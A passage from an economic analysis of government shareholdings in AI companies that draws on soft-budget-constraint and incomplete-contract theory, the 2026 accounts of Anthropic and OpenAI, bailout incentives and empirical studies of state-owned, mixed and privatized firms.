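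In their model, good projects finish in one stage and poor ones need two, but the funder can't tell them apart until it has paid for the first stage. Suppose each stage costs $1 billion and a poor project eventually brings in $1.4 billion. Nobody would knowingly start it, because the two stages cost $2 billion. But once the first billion is spent, the funder loses $600 million in total if it finishes the project and $1 billion if it stops. The funder would like to threaten to stop, but the managers know that it won't. Managers gain personally when a project is finished and lose when it is stopped early, so even those with poor projects ask for money.

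Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money among several funders. The first funder can then afford only one stage and needs a second funder, who can't observe how carefully the first has supervised the project. The second funder takes part of the return, so the first has less reason to supervise well, which makes the project worth less. If the expected return falls from $1.4 billion to $900 million, nobody will pay for the second stage. Managers of poor projects foresee this and don't apply for funding.

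A government has more money than any private funder and can print more, so it can keep funding a project that a private funder would abandon. It is more likely to do so if it cares about the welfare of the project's managers. Suppose a project needs a second $1 billion to finish, and finishing it is worth $300 million to its managers. A funder that counts only its own return would pay if it expected to get back more than $1 billion, but a government that also counts the managers' welfare would pay for any return above $700 million.

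Splitting the money also has a drawback. Some excellent projects take two stages too, and after the first they look like the poor ones. If funders never pay for a second stage, capable managers choose quick projects with modest returns. This is relevant to AI companies that raise money repeatedly before they make a profit. A patient government might support a good company until it succeeds or keep a bad one alive, and it might not be able to tell partway through which kind it was funding.

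Whether the constraint is soft depends on whether there is money for the next stage, so owning shares does not by itself soften it. Under the Sanders bill or OpenAI's proposal, the government would get its shares without paying for them, so it would have no earlier investment to rescue. But new money that saved the company would also save the value of the government's shares, so a rescue would bring the government a higher return than it would bring an outsider.

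### Harm that a contract cannot rule out

Shleifer and Vishny later worked with Oliver Hart on the opposite problem, private owners who care too much about costs. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), they consider a government that wants a service, such as a prison, and can either run it or hire a private company. The contract covers the basics, but nobody can list every situation in advance, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

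The manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lower quality, and for ways to improve quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the saving. A public manager needs the government's consent, and the two split the net gain. Even a private owner must negotiate with the government to be paid more for a quality improvement, and gets half the gain. The public manager gets half at most, and less if the government can use the idea and replace the manager.

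Suppose a cost cut would save $10 million, do $8 million of harm to the public and take $3 million of effort to find. Society would lose $1 million. A private owner would gain $7 million and make the cut. A public manager would get half of the $2 million left after subtracting the harm, which isn't worth the effort. Suppose another cut would also save $10 million but do no harm and take $6 million of effort. Society would gain $4 million. The private owner would make this cut as well, but the public manager, who would get only $5 million, wouldn't look for it.

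If *e* is the effort spent on cutting costs, *c*(*e*) the saving and *b*(*e*) the harm, the best effort for society satisfies *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. The private owner ignores the harm and puts in too much effort, stopping where *c*′(*e*) = 1. The public manager puts in too little, stopping where (*λ*/2)(*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)) = 1, where *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the harder the manager is to replace. Public ownership is better when the harm nearly cancels the saving, provided that quality improvements are unimportant or public managers have good incentives to make them.

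Prisons are the main example. Tennessee's evaluators counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff in a private prison over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 in two state prisons, although they thought differences in reporting might explain the gap. The contract for an immigration detention center in New Jersey specified what kinds of workers the private operator should hire, but the operator still hired people whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses.

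Hart and colleagues point out that regulation can be seen as this kind of incomplete contract, so their reasoning can extend to an AI company that sells to the public under safety rules. A rule that requires testing before release can't easily specify how hard the testers must try to find problems. An owner who cuts back on testing saves money, while the harm may fall on strangers. Hart and colleagues expect competition to protect quality in schools because parents can judge a school and leave, but an AI company's customers have no such reason to leave if somebody else suffers the harm.

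Hart and colleagues' model provides the best theoretical argument for public control of AI companies, but it doesn't settle the matter. They think the importance of innovation favors private ownership, and innovation matters a great deal in AI. AI also has something in common with both weapons design and the armed forces and nuclear weapons. They would leave weapons design to private companies as long as contracts can specify how the weapons must perform, but would keep the armed forces and nuclear weapons public because a private owner could hold the country to ransom.

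The argument also depends on the government having control. With non-voting shares, it would have no say over a cut in testing. Even half the votes may not help much, because shareholders rarely vote on the length of a test. The officials in charge must also care about the harm, as Hart and colleagues assume at first. If the official in the earlier example counted only money, the public manager would get $5 million, half of the full $10 million saving, for $3 million of effort, and would make the harmful cut. Hart and colleagues also consider selfish officials, and conclude that bribery leads to too much privatization and patronage leads to too little.

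### A loss-making unit with different owners

Suppose an AI company has a unit that loses $100 million a year, employs 1,000 people and will never recover. The official in charge of the public's shares would give up $60,000 of public money a year to save one job, so saving all 1,000 is worth $60 million a year to the official. The other shareholders care only about profit. This example ignores taxes for now.

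With a 5% stake, the public bears $5 million of the yearly loss, and the official wants to keep the unit open. But the shares carry no votes, and the other shareholders close the unit to save their $95 million. The official could offer a subsidy, but it would have to cover the whole $100 million loss, which is more than the jobs are worth to the official, so the unit closes as it would have without a public stake.

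With half the shares and half the votes, the public bears $50 million. That is less than $60 million, so the official votes to keep the unit open, and half the votes are enough to block a closure if it is put to a vote. Private shareholders lose $50 million a year to preserve jobs they don't value. The table also covers full public ownership and a 5% stake with a veto.

| Public stake | Official's power over the closure | Public's part of the yearly loss | Value of the jobs to the official | Result |
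|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $5 million | $60 million | Closes |
| 5% | Veto | $5 million | $60 million | Stays open |
| 50% | Half the votes | $50 million | $60 million | Stays open |
| 100% | Full control | $100 million | $60 million | Closes |

The half owner keeps the unit open when the sole owner would close it, because other shareholders bear part of the loss. But the half owner only narrowly prefers this. If the company pays the full corporate tax and can deduct the loss from its other profits, the public's share of the loss rises to 60.5%, and the official would prefer to close the unit. An official who counts a dollar of lost revenue as only 20 cents would keep it open even as the sole owner.

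### When a stake would raise or lower the pressure for profit

A public stake without votes or a veto leaves the pressure on managers to make a profit roughly unchanged. If the stake carries votes, that pressure falls when officials want jobs or safety more than dividends, and stays the same or rises when they mostly want dividends. The government already has legal power to regulate the company, so a stake mainly gives it a reason to regulate less strictly. For example, an official concerned with the budget would reject the $1 billion safety rule once the government owned half the company. The same stake can therefore reduce the board's interest in profit while increasing the regulator's.

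How much officials care about revenue affects both decisions. In Shleifer and Vishny's model without bribes, the more politically damaging it is for officials to give up public money, the fewer surplus workers the company hires, whoever controls it. A yearly dividend to voters might make giving up that money more damaging. This would be an improvement if politicians would otherwise have demanded useless jobs, but not if they would have demanded safety testing.

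Managers who expect a rescue are less careful about losses, while the government that would pay for it has more reason to want the company to earn money. The Sanders bill forbids its fund to pay for a rescue, but the funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model would also like to rule one out in advance, and it still pays once its first investment has been spent.

Private co-owners keep managers under pressure to make a profit as long as the managers answer to them. When politicians control the firm, private co-owners mostly just share the cost of what the politicians do with it. But Shleifer and Vishny's model leaves out future fundraising, and AI companies depend on investors for new money. Investors who expected the government to spend their profits would pay less for new shares or not buy them, which would restrain even a government with half the votes. The government would also have a reason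 to reassure investors, for example by promising light regulation.

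## What the accounts show about AI companies' profits and losses

Most AI companies spend more than they earn, so they depend on investors. One reply to Sanders and Schneier is that the government can't protect profits that don't exist. The accounts support this premise for OpenAI and xAI, only partly for Anthropic, and not at all for Google or Meta. The conclusion doesn't follow for any of them, because a share's price depends on the profits that investors expect in later years.

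### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It lost $693 million over the first half of the year, so it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter. The second-quarter profit was its first, as Williams notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

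OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked documents and from what it tells investors. TechSpot reports that documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has published OpenAI's 2026 results for each quarter. In the table, OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* (The Next Web), and its third-quarter revenue comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

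| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.67 billion loss | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion loss |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss | $10.0 billion | About $13.5 billion loss |

OpenAI's third-quarter loss in the table is an estimate. The company told investors that its adjusted loss was $10.9 billion, which excludes employees' pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the Journal put that pay at $2.6 billion. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion, if OpenAI left out nothing else.

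OpenAI's losses are much larger than Anthropic's. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's operating losses since the start of 2024 total about $65 billion, so the internal projection of $44 billion for 2023 to 2029, cited by Lichtenberg, is badly out of date.

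OpenAI's sales are growing faster than its losses. It had an adjusted loss of $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. It has told investors that it hopes to become profitable by 2030.

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue when a cloud company sells its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but it doesn't affect operating results, because Anthropic records its partners' share as a cost.

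### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI had tiny revenue for its size when it last stood alone. In the third quarter of 2025, a few months before SpaceX bought it, it had a net loss of $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million, Bloomberg reported in January 2026. Its results are now part of SpaceX's, where income from rocket launches and satellite internet can pay for some of its spending. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's costs are revenue for the owner of a competitor.

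Google and Meta don't need outside investors to pay for AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a net profit of about $132 billion for 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Neither company publishes a separate profit or loss for its AI models, and one would be hard to calculate because the same models also improve search results and choose advertisements.

The difference matters for tax because OpenAI has no profit to set its losses against and must save them for later years. Google can usually deduct its extra spending on AI, sooner or later, from its advertising profit, which saves it 21 cents of tax on each dollar. The Treasury therefore already bears about a fifth of the cost of Google's AI through lower tax receipts.

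The Sanders bill would end this arrangement for the companies it covers by making them split off their AI businesses. A separate Google DeepMind could no longer draw on the search engine's large profits and might have to raise money from investors, as OpenAI does. The public would then own half of a company that loses money.

### One company on five measures

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 include five measures of whether it makes money, each with a different result. All the figures except the gross margin come from Rijo and from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

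| Measure | What it leaves out | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Research, training of new models, marketing and most salaries | Probably above 50% in the second quarter |
| Adjusted operating income | Pay in shares and some other costs | $1.62 billion profit |
| Operating result | Interest, tax and revaluations of securities | $693 million loss |
| Net result | Nothing | $80.7 billion loss |
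| Free cash flow | Costs that use no cash | $3.45 billion surplus |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly the computing needed to answer their requests. The figure in the table is inferred from Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing spending of $5.6 billion, which would leave 52%. That spending appears to include training new models, a cost that gross margin excludes, so the true margin was probably higher. A high gross margin means that each new customer brings in more than it costs to serve, but the company may still have too few customers to pay for its research.

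Adjusted operating income deducts research costs and salaries but leaves out costs that the company chooses to exclude, especially pay in shares. Shareholders bear the cost of that pay, because each new share given to an employee makes every existing share a smaller part of the company. Companies defend the exclusion on the ground that no cash leaves the business. A 5% government stake in OpenAI would shrink as employees received new shares, but the matching shares in the Sanders bill would protect the Treasury.

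The operating result counts pay in shares, and this was enough to turn Anthropic's adjusted profit into a small loss.

Most of the $80.7 billion net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the right to receive them, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for the company. The same thing happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). The net losses therefore mostly reflect investors' higher valuation of the company. The value of any shares a government owned would have risen despite the reported losses.

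OpenAI's 2025 net loss of nearly $39 billion also includes a large revaluation from its conversion to a for-profit company. TechSpot writes that the loss was closer to $8 billion without the revaluation. That figure is hard to reconcile with the operating loss of $20.92 billion, which already excludes revaluations.

Free cash flow is the cash that comes in from the business minus what the company spends on buildings and equipment. Anthropic collected $3.93 billion and spent only $482 million on equipment, because it rented nearly all its computers. Free cash flow can be positive when profit is negative, because pay in shares uses no cash and a company may collect from customers before it has to pay suppliers. Cash burn is negative free cash flow, and it determines how soon a company must raise more money from investors. OpenAI's operating loss is not a measure of its cash burn, as 金融界 warns.

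People who say that AI companies make no profit usually mean operating or net profit. OpenAI makes no operating profit, while Anthropic's operating result is so close to zero that one unusual charge determines whether it is a profit or a loss.

### Whether a model earns back its cost

Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have offered a more hopeful explanation of the losses. They say each model earns enough to pay for its own development, but the company spends more than the surplus on a bigger successor. If that is true, an AI company could become profitable by spending less on the next model.

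*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, tested this on GPT-5. It estimated what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI publishes no accounts for single models, so the estimates cover all its products in those four months.

OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to serve users, including those who pay nothing, cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue. Staff who worked on the products cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and lawyers $0.2 billion. OpenAI was therefore roughly breaking even before paying for research and before paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an earlier agreement.

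Research costs are hard to assign to a single model because nobody can say exactly which experiments belong to which model. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the four months before GPT-5's release, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research. Even that was more than twice GPT-5's gross profit. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Competition led to the quick replacement, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

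The estimate is rough, as its makers admit. They raised their figure for computing costs in March 2026 after new information came in, and the research behind GPT-5 also helped OpenAI build later models. But the estimate shows how an AI company can sell its product for more than it costs to provide and still lose money for years, because the product goes out of date too quickly.

Anthropic's results have since shown that this isn't inevitable. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue covered everything it spent, including on developing models it hadn't yet released. But it made a loss again in the next quarter, partly because it had cut its prices. Nolan reports that the price cuts and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

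Because each model is replaced quickly, a safety rule that delays a release by two months takes away a large part of the time in which the model can earn money. If GPT-5 had been released two months late and OpenAI had still replaced it in December, the company would have lost about $1 billion, or half, of the gross profit it made from the model. A government that owned shares would bear some of that loss. If the rule delayed every competitor equally, however, each model would stay on sale for longer and the companies might lose very little.

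### What a shareholder in a loss-making company wants

The reply that there is no profit to protect is fairly strong for the corporate income tax, because OpenAI currently pays almost none. Even when the company becomes profitable, its past losses can offset up to 80% of each year's taxable profit. While those losses last, the Treasury would collect only about 4.2 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5% stake would raise that to about 9 cents.

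Share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, so a shareholder can lose money immediately. If OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $4.26 billion in value, whether or not the company had ever made a profit.

An investor who buys shares in OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion and wants to earn 15% a year needs the company to be worth about $1.5 trillion by 2030. If investors then pay 20 times its yearly profit after tax, OpenAI will have to earn about $75 billion a year, which is more than Meta earned in 2025. Other assumptions give other figures, but nobody would value a company at $852 billion if they expected it to keep losing money.

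Suppose a new rule delays all these future profits by one year without reducing them. At the same 15% discount rate, the company's value falls 13%, to about $741 billion. The owner of a 5% stake loses about $5.6 billion, although the company's loss this year hasn't changed. A government could therefore have more at stake in a young company that loses money than in an old one with steady profits, because nearly all the young company's value lies in years that the government's own rules can still affect.

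The owner of a loss-making company has somewhat different interests from the owner of a profitable one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Altman gave safety as the reason, but some sceptics thought the company wanted to cut spending before it sold shares to the public. The Next Web takes no side. A pause saves money, so an owner who cared only about this year's result would welcome it, but one who cared about the share price would worry that competitors might catch up. A government shareholder in OpenAI might therefore put up with large losses and still resist anything that slowed the company down.

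Long contracts for computing capacity make a government shareholder's position more delicate. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Tully, one group of these contracts is worth $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount. Costs that a company can't cut make its profit very sensitive to its sales. For example, a company with revenue of $100 billion and fixed costs of $90 billion makes $10 billion. A rule that reduces its revenue by 5% cuts its profit by half.

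Williams thinks Anthropic will need yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments. It may get there, since its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, though that was down from 144% in the quarter before. A regulator with a stake in Anthropic would know that the company had to keep growing very fast and that a strict rule might prevent that.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the shares briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed just above $97. A 5% stake would have been worth roughly $100 billion at the highest point and $84 billion at the close, a fall of $16 billion within hours that had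 nothing to do with Anthropic's sales or costs.

Buyers of these shares get very little control. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. If the government bought 5% of Anthropic on the stock market, it would have a strong interest in the share price but almost no say in how the company tests its models.

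### Whether losses would end in a rescue

A company that loses money can also cost the public money if the government rescues it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025 that the federal government could "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centers. Such a backstop is a loan guarantee, in which the government promises to repay the lenders if the company can't. It makes borrowing cheaper because the lenders no longer carry the risk.

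The reaction was hostile, and Friar soon wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking such a guarantee. Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees to build chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major makers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed.

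Sacks's argument is reasonable if a single company gets into trouble, but less so if several do at once. OpenAI's suppliers have built their plans around its promises, and The Next Web reports that the performance of Nvidia, Oracle and other large companies depends on OpenAI keeping those promises. In a crisis, these companies and their lenders would press for a rescue along with OpenAI, even if the government owned no shares in any of them.

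A stake would add to this pressure, and a larger stake would add more. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $852 billion with new money and nothing without it. A government that owned 5% would have shares worth $42.6 billion to protect, so as an investor it would pay up to that amount for a rescue, even if it got no new shares in return. A government that owned half would pay up to $426 billion. With a 5% stake, the government would lose money on a rescue that cost more than $42.6 billion on those terms, though it might still choose one to save jobs or keep a technology out of foreign hands.

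Guarantees are an even worse bargain for a small shareholder. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of OpenAI's borrowing, which saves the company $4 billion a year in interest. With a 5% stake, the Treasury would get $200 million of that saving and the other owners would get $3.8 billion. The Treasury alone would bear the risk that OpenAI can't repay. If it counted that risk properly, it wouldn't give a guarantee for the sake of its shares. But a guarantee might raise the share price the same day, and the Treasury would have to pay only if the company failed.

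The government's other holdings also affect its reasons for a rescue. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would lose its whole investment if OpenAI failed, but if it owned part of every AI company, it would recover some of that loss as OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic or Google. A broad fund should therefore be more willing to let one company fail. It would have far more to lose if the whole industry fell at once, and the Sanders fund would have the most to lose because it would also own half of the chipmakers.

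At OpenAI's present rate of loss, a soft budget constraint could cost billions even if managers became only slightly more confident of a rescue.

### Whether the public would receive overpriced shares

Some critics think that AI shares are far overpriced and that the public would end up holding them when the price collapsed. There is some evidence for this view. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $50 billion. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. The discrepancy encouraged talk of a bubble.

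Investors disagree about what these companies are worth. Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic expected to sell them for between $70 and $78. It sold them for $83, and some buyers paid almost $115 on the first day. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. Prices like these could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the accounts, which cover only the past.

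Overpricing would hurt the public most if the government bought its shares with cash, but under the Sanders bill and OpenAI's proposal it would get them for free. A tax that companies pay in shares also has an advantage over a tax on their market value, because nobody has to decide what the shares are worth. The Treasury would still own half of the company if the share price fell by 80%.

The objection is stronger when the government gives something up in return for the shares. If OpenAI hands over a 5% stake and expects gentler rules in return, as Zuckerman suspects, the public might think it was getting $42.6 billion. If the shares are worth only a quarter of that, the public would get less than $11 billion, and the gentler rules might stay.

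High share prices would also lead people to expect too much. If the Sanders fund's shares lost half their value and did not recover, the yearly payment would gradually fall from a little over $1,000 a person to a little over $500. By then Congress might have promised the money to hospitals or housing programs, and loosening AI regulation is one of the few ways it could try to raise the share price again.

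The fund couldn't avoid this by selling early. A private investor who thinks OpenAI is overpriced can sell within a day. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would have to find buyers for trillions of dollars of shares, and news of the sale would drive the price down before the fund had sold many of them.

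## Statistical comparisons of state-owned, mixed and private firms

State-owned firms are usually less profitable than private ones, though the two ought to be about equally profitable if governments pushed the companies they own to earn as much as possible. A 1982 review covered 48 comparisons of state and private production. State producers performed worse in 40, had lower costs in three, and showed no significant difference in the other five, according to *Performance of Government- and Privately-owned Corporations* (Picot and Kaulmann, 1989).

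That record fits Shleifer and Vishny's politicians, who spend a company's profit on jobs, better than it fits the profit-seeking government shareholder that Sanders and Schneier fear. But a government might overstaff its airline and also keep competitors off the airline's routes, and the profit from reduced competition would hide part of the cost of the extra staff. These profit comparisons are therefore better evidence of how governments act as owners than of how they regulate.

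### Large companies under different owners

Many early comparisons looked at monopolies such as post offices. *State as Investor and State as Owner* (1998) points out that most countries have only one post office, so nobody could tell whether it did badly because the state owned it or because it had no competitors. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) instead sorted the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983 into private, state-owned and mixed enterprises, and compared them on four measures of profitability and two of efficiency.

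The private companies were significantly more profitable and productive than the mixed and state-owned ones. More surprisingly, the mixed enterprises were no more profitable than the fully state-owned ones. In their survey of this research, *From State to Market*, Megginson and Netter (2001) take this result to mean that selling part of a state company may not be enough to improve it.

Some later results were more favorable to mixed enterprises. Vining and Boardman repeated the exercise in 1992 with 500 large Canadian companies, 93 of them mixed and 12 state-owned. The mixed enterprises did better than the state-owned ones but still fell far short of the private ones. In India, Sumit Majumdar calculated efficiency scores for 1973 to 1989 that averaged 0.975 for private companies, a little over 0.9 for mixed ones and about 0.65 for state-owned ones. A study of 23 international airlines was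 closer to the 1989 result. It found that a change from full state to full private ownership raised productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run, but a partial change made little difference.

The size of the state's share may explain some of this disagreement. George Tian studied 825 companies on the Shanghai stock exchange and found that a company's value fell as the state's share rose to about 45%, then increased as the share rose further. Shleifer and Vishny's theory offers one reason, which is that the state bears more of the cost of a politician's favors when its stake is larger. Tian's data come from China in the late 1990s, so his finding may not apply to OpenAI. Still, an average over all mixed enterprises combines 5% stakes with 50% stakes and can't show the effect of either.

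Malatesta and Dewenter (2001), in *State-Owned and Privately Owned Firms*, used 1,369 yearly records from Fortune magazine's lists of the world's largest companies for 1975, 1985 and 1995. Of these, 147 were from government-owned firms. After adjusting for company size, industry, location and the business cycle, they found that private companies were again more profitable, often by a wide margin, and had less debt and used less labor. Shleifer and Vishny would expect the state firms' extra labor, and Kornai would expect the extra debt from managers who think the state will cover their losses.

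### Which companies end up in state hands

States often take over firms that are about to fail, and when they sell, they tend to start with the healthy ones because buyers want those. Both habits leave the state with weak companies, which would compare poorly with private ones even if ownership had no effect.

In a hypothetical country with ten companies of the same size in the same industry, five earn 10% a year on their assets and five earn 2%, whoever owns them. If the state holds four of the weak companies and one of the strong ones, its companies earn 3.6% on average and the private ones earn 8.4%. A researcher who adjusted for size and industry would still find a gap of almost five percentage points and might blame state ownership for it.

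The AI proposals would probably avoid the usual form of this problem, in which governments take stakes in failing companies. The Sanders bill would take shares in every company above a certain size, and OpenAI offered its 5% while investors were competing to put money into it. The poor average record of state companies partly reflects rescues of declining steelworks and shipyards, so a public stake may do less harm to a company like OpenAI than that record suggests.

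A better test would use companies that a government acquired for reasons unrelated to their performance. The United States acquired such companies in the Second World War, when it seized shares that belonged to German and Japanese owners. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin studied 17 of them. The government held between 35% and 100% of their common stock, in some cases for as long as 23 years. They could find comparable private companies for only five, though these made up 61% of the group's book value, and they found no significant difference in performance. Director turnover was unusually high, but managers kept their jobs about as long as managers elsewhere.

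This is probably the closest historical parallel to the AI proposals in the literature, since the US government was the owner and had not paid for the shares. Megginson and Netter attribute the result to competition and to the government acting as a passive investor with no agenda of its own. The government also meant to sell the companies eventually, so it had a reason to keep their value up. This is reassuring to anyone who worries about waste, but less so for Sanders and Schneier, because it means that a federal shareholder can care about a company's value much as a private one does. However, with only five companies, even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

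### Before and after privatization

Another way to deal with selection is to compare each company with itself, using the three years before a government sold shares in it to the public and the three years after. A company that was always weak or always strong then doesn't distort the comparison. Megginson and Netter combine three studies that used this method on a little over 200 companies. Profitability here means net profit as a percentage of sales.

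| Study | Where and when | Average before sale | Average after sale | Companies that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh | 18 countries, 1961–89 | 5.5% | 8.0% | 69% |
| Boubakri and Cosset | 21 developing countries, 1980–92 | 4.9% | 11.0% | 63% |
| D'Souza and Megginson | 25 countries, 1990–94 | 14% | 17% | 71% |

Across the three studies, average profits rose from 8.6% to 12.6% of sales. The typical company gained less. In the developing countries, for example, the average rose by six percentage points but the median change was under two, so a few very large improvements account for much of the increase. About a third of the companies became less profitable or stayed the same.

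Comparing a company with itself doesn't remove every bias. Governments tend to sell their more profitable companies through public share offerings, and only companies sold in this way appear in the table. The economy may also have been growing, or the government may have opened the market to competitors in the same year. When Carlos Macquieira and Salvador Zurita adjusted their results for 22 Chilean companies to allow for changes at other Chilean firms, many of the improvements were no longer statistically significant. *The Performance of State-Owned Enterprises and Newly Privatized Firms*, a study of Egypt, makes the same criticism of the method and compares the companies Egypt sold with similar ones it kept.

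Megginson and Netter consider a study by Roman Frydman and three colleagues the best attempt to deal with selection. The researchers studied 506 medium-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, comparing companies sold early with companies that were still state-owned at first and sold later. Privatization helped, but mostly by raising revenue, and mostly when the buyers were outsiders rather than the company's own managers or workers.

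Some companies improved before they were privatized, while the state still owned them, which is evidence against the view that state owners can't run a company for profit. Malatesta and Dewenter followed 63 large companies and found that operating profit rose in the years before the sale but not after it. Several British companies also improved before their sale and not afterward. Canadian National, a state railway that had been much less productive than its private rival, had caught up by the time the government sold it in 1995. These companies presumably improved because ministers planning a sale wanted a good price.

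Poland went further and improved its state companies without selling them. In 1990 it freed prices, let in imports and convinced companies that it would not bail them out. Most of the manufacturers in a study by Brian Pinto and two colleagues performed significantly better within three years. A hard budget constraint and some competition produced much of the improvement that economists had expected from private owners. This supports Bruenig's point that state owners can behave either way, depending on what the officials in charge want.

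### Who paid for the higher profits

A company can raise its profit by making better products with fewer resources, which makes society richer, or by charging customers more or paying workers less, which only transfers money. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes separated these sources for 218 companies that Mexico sold by 1992. Operating profitability rose by 24 percentage points while the number of employees fell by half. They attribute 64% of the gain to higher productivity, 31% to money that had previously gone to the dismissed workers, and 5% to higher prices. On those figures, roughly 15 of the 24 points were a gain to society and the other 9 were transfers from workers and customers.

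The gains can be divided very differently elsewhere. When Britain broke up and sold its electricity generating board in 1990, costs fell substantially, but David Newbery and Michael Pollitt calculated that producers and their shareholders gained more than the total benefit, leaving consumers and the government worse off. Airline passengers did better after the sale of British Airways, when fares fell by 14.3% on the routes where it competed with foreign airlines. Air Canada's fares didn't fall when the state reduced its share from 100% to 57%, but they fell by 13.7% after it sold the rest.

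In a World Bank study of 12 large companies, mostly airlines and utilities, in Britain, Chile, Malaysia and Mexico, Ahmed Galal and three colleagues tried to count everyone's gains and losses from privatization. They estimated how each company would have done if the state had kept it. Society as a whole gained in 11 of the 12 cases, by an average of 26% of the company's sales before privatization. So the higher profits often went with a better result for the public. But it takes a study of this kind to establish that, and Megginson and Netter acknowledge that few of the others examine the effects on consumers or check whether a company was simply using its market power.

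For AI companies, these comparisons leave out safety. If a public shareholder made OpenAI spend an extra $1 billion a year on testing, OpenAI would look less efficient in any of them, even if the testing prevented $2 billion of harm to other people. It would look just as inefficient if the shareholder had made it spend the $1 billion on idle staff.

### Minority stakes in Brazil

Most of the evidence so far concerns companies that a government controls or used to control. Brazil's national development bank, BNDES, has instead bought minority stakes in many listed companies. Lazzarini and Musacchio (2011) followed 296 listed Brazilian companies between 1995 and 2003 and compared each with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as a strong brand or a bad location. When the bank bought shares, both return on assets (yearly profit divided by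 the value of everything a company owns) and investment in factories, equipment and the like rose.

In 2013, after collecting data for later years, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio published another paper titled *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*. They again found that the bank's stakes raised return on assets, and they could explain more about when this happened. The stakes increased investment at companies that had good projects but couldn't raise the money for them. For example, a company can't profitably borrow at 20% to build a plant that would earn 15% a year. A state bank can make the project possible by buying shares and waiting for its return. Because the state holds only a minority of the shares, politicians find it harder to give their supporters jobs at the plant.

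The benefit was much smaller in companies that belonged to business groups, sets of firms under one controlling owner, often a family. A group can move money from one firm to another, so its members needed the bank less. The controlling owner can also use the bank's money to help a different firm in the group, at the expense of the minority shareholders, including the bank. Lazzarini and Musacchio had already found a weaker effect in pyramids, where an owner controls a company that controls another company, and so on.

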